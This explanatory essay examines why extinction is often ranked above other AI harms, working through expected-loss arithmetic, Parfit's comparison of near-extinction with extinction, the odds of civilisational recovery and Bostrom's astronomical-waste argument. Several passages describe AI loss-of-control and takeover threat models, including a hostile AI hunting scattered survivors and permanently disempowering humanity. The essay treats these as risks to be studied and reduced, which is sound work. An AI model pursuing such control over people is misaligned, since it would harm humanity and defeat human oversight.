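# Irreversibility and Lost Future Value: Why Extinction Is Ranked Above Other AI Harms

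## What is being compared when AI harms are ranked

Anyone who wants to reduce the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide which to work on first. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, rank human extinction above every other harm AI could cause, usually because nobody could undo it and because it would prevent everything that might have followed. Critics reject one or both of these reasons, and some think the ranking draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Most of the arguments are older than today's AI systems and come from moral philosophy and environmental economics.

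The AI harms being ranked differ widely in severity and in how certain they are. Criminals already use AI to make material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these harms well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. They describe other risks as more uncertain but possibly severe, including loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Some theorists think this could kill everyone on Earth.

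Suppose a government can afford to prevent only one of two harms. The first is faulty medical advice from AI systems, which will certainly kill 1,000 people. The second is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system will kill all 8 billion people alive. Which should the government prevent?

### Expected loss

The usual way to compare a certain harm with an unlikely one is by expected loss, which is a harm's probability multiplied by its magnitude, or how bad it would be if it happened. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to gains: a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain, because its expected gain is 100 lives. For the government above, the faulty advice has an expected loss of 1,000 lives and the extinction risk has one of 8,000, so the extinction risk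 ranks higher.

That result depends on the probability of extinction. At one in 100 million, the expected loss from extinction falls to 80 lives and the faulty advice ranks first. The result also depends on whose lives are counted. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and lives of 100 years. If a life that never begins counts as a loss in the way a death does, the expected loss from extinction is far larger.

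| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, counting the 8 billion people now alive | Expected loss, counting 500 trillion future people too (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 5 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 500 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 5 million |

The danger is the same in both columns. In the bottom row, only the magnitude determines whether extinction ranks below the 1,000 certain deaths or far above them. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) makes the general point in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that even a minuscule probability of extinction can be a very large risk if the loss of future value is large enough.

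People who worry about extinction from AI mostly have much higher probabilities in mind. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5% chance of extinction or something like it from advanced AI, and 10% on one version of the question. These figures are considered guesses, since there is no record of past cases to check them against. Still, at 5% the expected loss is 400 million of the people now alive, so extinction outranks the 1,000 certain deaths even without counting future generations.

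Future people matter more to the ranking when extinction is compared with another enormous disaster, or when the decision is about a particular safety measure. A safety measure should be judged by how much it lowers the risk. One that cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9999% removes one chance in a million, which is the middle row of the table. Coleman and colleagues therefore say the argument that even a low probability of extinction would justify prioritizing its prevention holds only if society can do something meaningful about it. They also note that multiplying probability by value is the most prominent theory of rational choice but has rivals, some of them formulated with extinction in mind.

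### Extinction, near-extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans, leaving no descendants. Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves survivors who might rebuild. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is a risk of one. The last two definitions follow one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013.

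The term "existential catastrophe" is wider than "extinction" because some outcomes seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. Greaves (2023) lists several in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. The nuclear war begins as near-extinction and becomes an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover.

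An outcome can count as "permanent" even if there is a small chance of reversing it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last as long as humanity does, though rebels have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. She thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, because its arrival makes a far worse future overwhelmingly likely. Physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually, so the extinction people fear is an early one.

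The words "leaving no descendants" also matter. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so by his definition a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could kill every human being and humanity would still exist in the form of the machine. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that two people can therefore agree that "human extinction should be avoided" while one hopes to preserve the species and the other hopes to replace it. Greaves argues that replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that make humans special. The cases that follow avoid this dispute by assuming that the remaining AI has no moral standing of its own.

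### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Extinction is irreversible, and people often give that as the whole reason for ranking it first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible" in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The word can describe an effect that is impossible or extremely difficult to undo on any timescale that matters, or a choice that nobody can revisit after learning more. Economists mostly use the second meaning. For example, a firm that spends money on advertising cannot get it back, so it gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its mind. It would keep that chance if it put the money in a bank account instead.

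A choice can be irreversible before it has hurt anyone. If a government handed its essential functions to an AI system that nobody could later switch off, it would lose the power to reconsider, even if the system ran well for years. With extinction, both the choice and the harm would be irreversible, because nobody would be left to repair the damage or learn from the mistake.

But a single death is irreversible too. Sunstein says this is true of any living creature's death and, strictly speaking, of everything that happens, including an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Many other losses are reversible to some degree. People can restore a felled forest, for example, but it takes time and money. Sunstein concludes that permanence makes an existing harm worse. A permanent change that hurts nobody is no reason for alarm.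 Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, mostly because death is a more serious harm than illness and only partly because it is permanent.

Permanence alone cannot set extinction apart from other AI harms. A patient's death from faulty AI advice is as permanent as a death in an AI takeover. Extinction would mean eight billion such deaths. It would be worse than the sum of those deaths only if it also caused some other permanent loss.

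A loss can be as large as extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all. They die without descendants, and life returns to normal from 2200. With enough victims, the damage would equal that of extinction, even though it would end. She calls the case unrealistic, but it shows that size and permanence are separate properties, which happen to go together in the disasters that people actually fear.

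According to Sunstein, people who call a loss irreversible may also mean that what was lost is unique. When a species of tiger dies out, no sum of money or quantity of other goods is the same kind of thing as the species. He does not conclude that the tiger is infinitely valuable. If the point also applies to humanity, it gives a reason to regard extinction as different from other disasters, but it does not establish how much worse extinction is.

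### Going extinct and being extinct

Extinction would also mean the loss of humanity's future. Whether that loss makes extinction worse depends partly on how people who will never exist should count, and philosophers disagree about this. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Extinction would then mean losing all the well-being of everyone who would have lived, provided that their lives would have been good on balance. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who never exist cannot be worse off, so their absence does not itself make extinction worse.

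Torres classifies views about extinction using a related distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the process in which people die, and being extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no people. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone may dread a painful death but not the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both.

Nearly everyone accepts that going extinct would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or die early against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts the main positions by what they add to it.

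On the equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death involved in dying out, and "extinction" just means the largest possible number of casualties.

The further-loss view holds that extinction is bad both because of the harm of dying out and because of the loss of what would have come afterwards. Supporters of the total view mean the loss of future well-being. Some philosophers point instead to unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, some to art and friendship, and some to the possibility that humans are the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons. Someone who rejects the total view can therefore still hold a further-loss view.

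Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to continue existing, for instance because human life contains so much suffering or because humans destroy the rest of nature. Few of them want anybody killed. The philosopher David Benatar, one of the best known, accepts extinction only if it comes about because people choose not to have children.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of how bad a catastrophe is as it kills more and more people over a week. Almost everyone agrees that the line rises with each death until the last person dies. It then goes flat for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists and drops for pro-extinctionists. Further-loss theorists can also disagree about the size of the jump. Those who think the further losses are moderate have much less reason to rank extinction above every other harm than those who count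 trillions of future lives.

The positions disagree more about extinction without violence. Suppose a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last human dies peacefully about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in this, because nobody suffered or died early. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. A further-loss theorist would still consider it a colossal loss, and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nearly everyone who holds one of these views would call it terrible if the superintelligence killed everyone by force instead, so saying that extinction by AI would be terrible does not show which view a person holds.

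The choice of view affects where money and effort go. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and is sceptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone, but still supports measures against catastrophes that could cause extinction, because of the suffering and death they would bring. An equivalence theorist can accept all the arithmetic in the left-hand column of the table above and rank a 5% chance of extinction well above AI-assisted fraud. But an equivalence theorist has no reason to give special priority to preventing extinction over preventing a disaster that kills nearly as many people and leaves a few alive. A further-loss theorist may see a vast difference between those two disasters, and may want to spend far more on preventing extinction even if other catastrophes then get less attention.

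The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that losing everyone would be far worse than losing almost everyone. The death tolls in his comparison are nearly the same, so if he is right, something other than the number of deaths must make extinction so much worse.

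## Parfit's argument that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". Psychologists have since tested his guess about what most people would pick.

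Parfit thinks the difference is so large because so much of human history may lie ahead. He writes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would fill less than half a second. Extinction would eliminate all the history still to come, while near-extinction might eliminate very little of it if the survivors' descendants carried on.

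Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because they judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, which extinction would vastly reduce. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, by which Parfit means progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. They would agree because they expect the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries. Parfit thought ethics without religion had the furthest to go, because by his account many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

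He also cites Sidgwick, though Sidgwick's remark about the greatest conceivable crime concerned universal childlessness, not the destruction of mankind. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) discusses when one person may break a rule that people in general ought to keep, using celibacy as an example. One person may choose it because there is no fear that too many others will do the same. His judgment of universal celibacy assumed, as is commonly believed, that human happiness is superior to that of other animals.

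In a 2016 talk, Parfit described a similar case. Everyone chooses to live for 1,000 years, even though it means they cannot have children, and human history ends when they die. He thought this would be very bad, even though it would be worse for nobody, because of what later generations could have achieved in a billion years on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

The comparison between the two wars depends on the premise that survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would rebuild, since otherwise the rest of civilised history would be lost in that war too. Parfit does not argue that they would rebuild. He writes only that the difference between the wars "may" be the difference between a few thousand years of civilisation and all the rest of its history.

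### How likely recovery has to be

A simple calculation, which is not Parfit's, makes clear how much depends on that premise. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that F more people will live if civilisation continues. After a war that kills 99%, the survivors rebuild with probability r, and the same F people's worth of future follows. If they fail to rebuild, there are no future lives. The expected number of lives, present and future, is then:

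- 8 billion + F with peace
- 0.08 billion + rF with near-extinction
- zero with extinction

The gap between peace and near-extinction is 7.92 billion + (1 − r)F. The gap between near-extinction and extinction is 0.08 billion + rF. Parfit's ranking holds only if the gap between near-extinction and extinction is the larger, which works out as

(2r − 1)F > 7.84 billion.

If r is one half or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the ranking fails no matter how many people the future might hold. Even a fairly small future population is enough for the ranking to hold once r is well above one half.

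| Probability that survivors rebuild (r) | Future lives needed for Parfit's ranking (F) | Gap between near-extinction and extinction, as a multiple of the gap between peace and near-extinction, when F is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No number is enough | Just under 1 |
| 0.51 | 392 billion | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 39.2 billion | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 billion | 9 |
| 0.99 | 8 billion | 99 |

The right-hand column matters because Parfit said "very much greater", not just "greater". If the future is enormous and r is 0.6, losing the last 1% of people is only one and a half times as bad as losing the first 99%, and it becomes vastly worse only if recovery is close to certain.

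The middle column is less demanding. In *With a Whimper*, the economists Spears and Geruso (2023) warn that birth rates already normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise. The forum post *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper* puts their projection at just 30 billion future humans. Even then, Parfit's ranking would hold if r were above about 0.63.

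For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every life, present or future, is worth living and counts equally. It also assumes that rebuilding either succeeds completely or fails completely, that delay does no harm, and that the rebuilt world is as good as the one the war destroyed. Finally, it assumes that peace leads to no later disasters.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the survivors might rebuild only in part, r can stand for the average share of future lives that would remain after the war, and the inequality is the same. If future lives count for less than present ones, more of them are needed for the inequality to hold, but r must still be above one half. Members of Parfit's other group could count future achievements instead of future lives. If they ignored the number of people killed, they would also need r to be above one half.

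### Whether the survivors would stay alive

People would first have to live through the collapse, and few researchers have studied whether they could. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The two deadlier ones also wreck infrastructure and cool the climate. She thinks extinction within about a generation is exceedingly unlikely if 50% die, very unlikely if 90% die, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die. Parfit's war kills 99% of people, which would leave 80 million alive today, so it falls between her 90% and 99.99% cases.

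Much of her argument is about how few people humanity would need to recover. She puts the minimum viable population, the number with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at between 100 and 1,000. Even a smaller group might recover. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population grew rapidly.

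Survivors would also have time to learn. Rodriguez estimates that food stocks and other leftover goods would last between a year and a decade, depending on how many people competed for them. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers who already grow their own food. The severity of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, would vary by region. In the models she cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C, so farming could probably continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

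Her strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. She imagines 8 million survivors, a tenth as many as Parfit's war would leave, living in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 800 would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but that requires believing that a group the size of a small city would almost certainly die out.

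The arithmetic treats each group's fate as independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect all of them, and the more their fates are linked, the more she underestimates the danger. She worries most about a disaster that confines everyone to one region, where a single drought or epidemic could reach them all. The Franklin expedition is one discouraging precedent. More than 100 of its members, well equipped but stranded in the Arctic, died because they did not know how to hunt in a place where the local Inuit lived well.

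She describes the work as a first step. She spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions and relied partly on popular books and interviews. But she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left, at least a thousand times fewer than would survive Parfit's war. Her estimates would have to be badly wrong for a 99% loss to lead to extinction by itself, as long as the original cause of the disaster has gone.

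### Whether they would rebuild

Parfit's argument depends on the survivors rebuilding civilisation. If a few million farmers survived but never regained science or industry, humanity would have only a small part of the future he had in mind. According to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe.

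In a companion draft, Rodriguez asks what would happen if survivors went back to hunting and gathering and had to repeat both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She expects that they would develop farming again, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age. Industrialisation has happened only once, so it is unclear whether Britain was lucky. Some historians think Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention.

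Survivors would have some advantages over the first farmers and industrialists, including books, seed vaults, scrap metal, engines to take apart, and the knowledge that fertiliser, vaccines and electric power are possible. Rodriguez estimates that these would make recovery between 3 and 90 times faster than the original development, which took humans some 250,000 years. Her best guess for the time needed is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Even 33,000 years is a tiny delay compared with a billion, so assuming that delay loses no value introduces little error.

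She then puts the odds of recovering technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%. She gets these figures by comparing the recovery time with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe humanity out, roughly one chance in 870,000 each year. The figures therefore give the chance that humanity lasts long enough to recover, assuming it would eventually recover. They leave out the possibility that industry never returns or that people destroy themselves before they recover. So although the figures would easily satisfy Parfit's ranking, they should not be read as estimates of r.

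When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and said that permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

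Other writers have also been fairly hopeful. Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* summarises a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. It concludes that humanity would probably recover, perhaps after centuries, though the loss of easily mined coal could make industrialising very hard. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, commented on a post of the video that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely. These three opinions are not independent, because Rodriguez's draft draws heavily on conversations with Belfield, and she thanks MacAskill for guiding the project.

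Pessimists mainly worry that the first industrial civilisation has used up resources the next one would need. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, argues that without easily reached fossil fuels survivors could not follow the original path to industry, and asks whether a second scientific revolution would be certain. *Population After a Catastrophe* goes further and concludes that a society knocked back to a preindustrial level would probably go extinct eventually. That conclusion depends on the whole world falling that far, and a commenter doubted that a disaster killing 90% of people would set every society back to that level.

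It also matters what recovery would lead to. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises writers on the subject for rarely defining "recovery", and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains the technology to cause its own collapse. On that definition, a recovered civilisation is back in the danger it failed to escape before, and might collapse again with fewer resources left for the next attempt. *Population After a Catastrophe* predicts that a recovered world would have very different values from today's, which could make its future better or worse than the one that was lost.

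No estimate of r deserves much confidence, because industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide and had to rebuild. The arguments above make a value over one half plausible after a war or pandemic that kills 99% of people, but they give much weaker support for a value close to 1, which Parfit's "very much greater" requires.

### Whether the population would grow back

Technology could recover while the population stayed small. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that Parfit's ranking depends on a premise they call Recovery, that any change in population short of extinction is temporary. They checked this premise against three models of how many children people have.

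Only the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, clearly supports the idea that the population would return to its earlier size after a disaster. In this model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land for each survivor, so people become richer and can afford more children, and the population grows back.

If social norms determine family size instead, survivors will have as many children as they would have had anyway, so a population cut by half will remain half as large as it would have been. Parfit's war would then eliminate 99% of future lives along with 99% of present ones, making r 0.01. The gap between peace and near-extinction would be 99 times the gap between near-extinction and extinction, which would reverse his ranking.

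In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern birth rates, the population loss can even grow over time. When workers are scarce, wages rise, and time spent raising children costs parents more in lost earnings, so some have fewer children. Using standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden found that a disaster killing more than about 13% of people would eventually reduce the population by an even larger percentage. This assumes the disaster leaves buildings and machines intact, as a pandemic might. If a war killed half the people and destroyed half of all capital, each worker would have as much equipment as before and wages would not change. Parents would have no economic reason to change how many children they have, and the population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been.

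These results seriously challenge the assumption that population recovers automatically. They are much weaker as forecasts, because fertility norms would have to stay fixed for thousands or millions of years, through a collapse that changed almost everything else. Alexandrie and Eden say that economists broadly regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern societies, but a world reduced to subsistence farming would be more like the one Malthus described than like the present. Alexandrie and Eden also grant that future technology could change how people reproduce.

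Their paper asks where an extra dollar would do the most good, a slightly different question from Parfit's. They suppose that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same expected number of present lives whichever risk it goes to. The best use of the dollar then depends on the percentage of future lives lost for each percent of present lives lost. For extinction this ratio is 1. For a disaster that killed 99% of people and eliminated half of all future lives, it would be about 0.5, so preventing extinction would still be the better use of the dollar. With no recovery at all, the two would tie. On these assumptions, preventing extinction can therefore deserve extra money even when r is below one half and Parfit's own ranking fails.

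### When the cause is an AI that remains active

The case for recovery assumes that the catastrophe ends, as wars, pandemics and asteroid impacts do. A hostile AI might still be operating when the survivors left their shelters, and none of Rodriguez's three cases includes such an opponent.

People are hard to wipe out, which also counts against careless predictions of AI extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone predicting extinction has to explain both how an AI disaster would begin and why human intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live in scattered places and in different conditions, and some might adapt.

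An active AI could supply part of that explanation, because it would undermine the independence on which Rodriguez relies. Take her 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out for local reasons, and add a 20% chance that an AI finds and kills every group. The chance of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to just over 20%, and no number of extra groups would bring it below 20%. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

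Other reasons for optimism weaken too. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would wipe one another out with weapons of mass destruction, partly because people who could not restore a power grid would struggle to use such weapons worldwide. An AI with working factories and power stations would not have that difficulty. The commenter on *Population After a Catastrophe* notes that some AI disasters might leave more industry than before, even with 90% of people dead. Rodriguez also expects scattered survivors to find one another with radios and signal fires, but these would also reveal their positions to an AI.

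Survivors might fail to rebuild even if the AI never hunted them. They would need farmland, metals and energy, and an AI that controlled these resources could reserve them for other uses indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but have no realistic way of regaining influence over the future.

The survivors' prospects depend largely on whether the AI could keep itself running. If it needed people to maintain its power supply and make its chips, it might break down in the collapse it had caused, leaving the survivors in much the same position as after a pandemic. If it could maintain itself, they could rebuild only if somebody disabled it or it left them enough room. r can be no higher than the probability that one of these things happens. If that probability is below one half, Parfit's ranking fails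 for this kind of near-extinction, whatever the size of F. Most of the expected loss would come when the AI took control, before the last survivors died.

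## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and the maxipok rule

Parfit's comparison needs only a long future on Earth. Bostrom estimated how many people might live elsewhere if humanity spread into space. The number is so large that even a second's delay in spreading seems a disaster, yet he concluded that whether humanity reaches that future matters far more than how soon.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

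Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use this energy to support people living good lives. Until one does, the energy is permanently lost, along with the lives it could have supported, and Bostrom calls this loss astronomical waste.

His main estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and supposes that future people's minds run on computers. It goes as follows:

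- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
- With technology that engineers have already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second. All the stars together could power 10⁵⁵.
- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time.
- If each life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives go unlived in every century of delay. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

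Bostrom repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of over 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom cites a higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but declines to rely on it. It assumes that people could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom's own inputs are also rough, but he says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge.

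### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

These numbers seem to imply that a utilitarian must drop everything else and accelerate technology. Bringing colonisation forward by a single second would add 10²⁹ lives, far more than any charity could save by helping existing people.

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because an existential catastrophe would prevent colonisation altogether. People could realistically change the date of colonisation by only years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. A catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that time. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

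Bostrom does not show the working, but a simple version is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value each year. Raising the probability of this future by one percentage point adds 1% of its total value in expectation, or 10 million years' worth. Starting 10 million years late would lose the same amount.

The number of lives per second does not affect this result, because the same figure, whether 10²⁹ or 10¹³, multiplies both the loss from delay and the benefit of safety, and so cancels out. The result depends on how long the delay is compared with the future.

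| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk | Cut in risk that would justify a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 percentage point |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.000001 percentage points |

Ord gives a more general formula in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He compares the share of humanity's future that a delay removes with the proportional rise in humanity's chance of survival. If a safety measure cuts the risk from 20% to 19%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, a proportional increase of 1.25%. In a billion-year future, that measure would be worth a delay of about 12 million years.

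Ord's formula also allows some years to be better than others. Bringing all progress forward by a year in effect replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, so speed matters more if history ends at a peak. But for a one-year advance to outweigh a one-percentage-point cut in risk in a billion-year future, the final year would have to be about 10 million times as valuable as the average one.

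The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar result from the age of the universe. The universe has existed for more than 10 billion years, so it probably loses no more than about one part in 10 billion of its resources each year. A decade of delay would then waste about a billionth of the value humanity could attain. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would waste a thousandth of that value in expectation, which is a million times as much.

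All these calculations assume that something external, such as the stars burning out, fixes the date when humanity's future ends, so a late start shortens that future. But Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that progress might also bring the end forward. Suppose that civilisations always destroy themselves soon after inventing a certain weapon. Delaying all progress by a year would also delay the weapon by a year, so people would lose nothing and gain an extra year at today's quality of life.

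If the end of humanity works like that, the case for speed fails. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but he notes that if humanity's final years would be 10 times as good as the present, even a 10% chance of a fixed end date would make faster progress good on average. This supports progress in general, but it does not strengthen the case for speed over safety, because the table already assumes a fixed end date.

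### Whether delaying AI would reduce the risk

Bostrom's argument implies how long a delay would be worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Whether slowing a particular technology would reduce risk at all is a separate question, and he did not think safety always meant going slowly. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. He also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe in itself, so any delay would have to be temporary.

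People still argue about AI policy in these terms. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls Bostrom's essay the intellectual foundation of the view he opposes. He would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He expects that decade to bring nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented.

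Barnett's refusal is easy to understand if only people now alive count. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, less than a tenth of the number who might die because of the delay. By Bostrom's arithmetic, however, the ten-year delay is worthwhile if humanity's future would otherwise last more than 1,000 years.

Barnett gives several reasons not to settle the matter by appealing to the distant future. An AI that killed everyone might colonise space itself, in which case the loss would be astronomical only if its civilisation had much less value than a human one. He also thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Finally, he doubts that delay would make AI much safer, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, which allowed people to find and fix faults.

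Barnett's doubts about delay would not be enough on their own. In a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, so he would need to show that delay does almost nothing to reduce risk or makes matters worse. His argument from experience could support the second claim if a pause deprived developers of lessons they needed. Otherwise he has to rely on his objections to counting the distant future at all.

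In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how much safety a delay might bring in the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In Gan's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the same development path, reaching each stage at most a year late. If safety research is productive enough, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

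Delaying a year for a risk reduction of that size would pass Barnett's own test many times over. But the 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Barnett thinks the true risk is very low. Gan also stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for estimating them.

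### The assumptions behind the argument

Bostrom's argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that most present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. If future lives would be bad on balance, the argument would instead imply that each second of delay is a benefit.

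The argument also depends on value adding up across people, so that one person's happiness counts just as much however many others are happy. Bostrom says this need not be true of everything that matters. Diversity, for instance, might increase more slowly as the population grows. His conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is good does add up.

An extreme alternative is to judge the world by its average well-being. If almost everyone who ever lived were a future person, the average would be almost the same with a trillion future people as with a trillion trillion, and the size of the future would stop mattering. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers what happens if an enormous "background population" exists that present choices do not affect. Future people then raise or lower the average in proportion to their number, so a larger future again makes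 existential catastrophe worse. Some views that do not simply add up value can therefore still support an argument from astronomical numbers.

The most fragile assumption is that a good thing matters just as much if it happens later. Economists often discount the future, sometimes for reasons that do not apply here. For example, an extra dollar may be worth less to later people because they will be richer, but Bostrom is counting well-being, not dollars. The kind of discounting that conflicts with this assumption is pure time preference, or caring less about well-being just because it comes later.

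Even a low rate of pure time preference greatly shortens the delay that a reduction in risk can justify. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless future of equally good years is worth about 100 years at full value. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year, instead of 10 million. At a rate of 0.001%, it would justify a delay of about 1,000 years, which is still far longer than any delay people are likely to cause.

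Bostrom is right that his conclusion about the size of the waste can hold under some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years requires a discount rate extremely close to zero. Ord defends a rate of exactly zero. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit, and says that moral philosophers agree in rejecting pure time preference.

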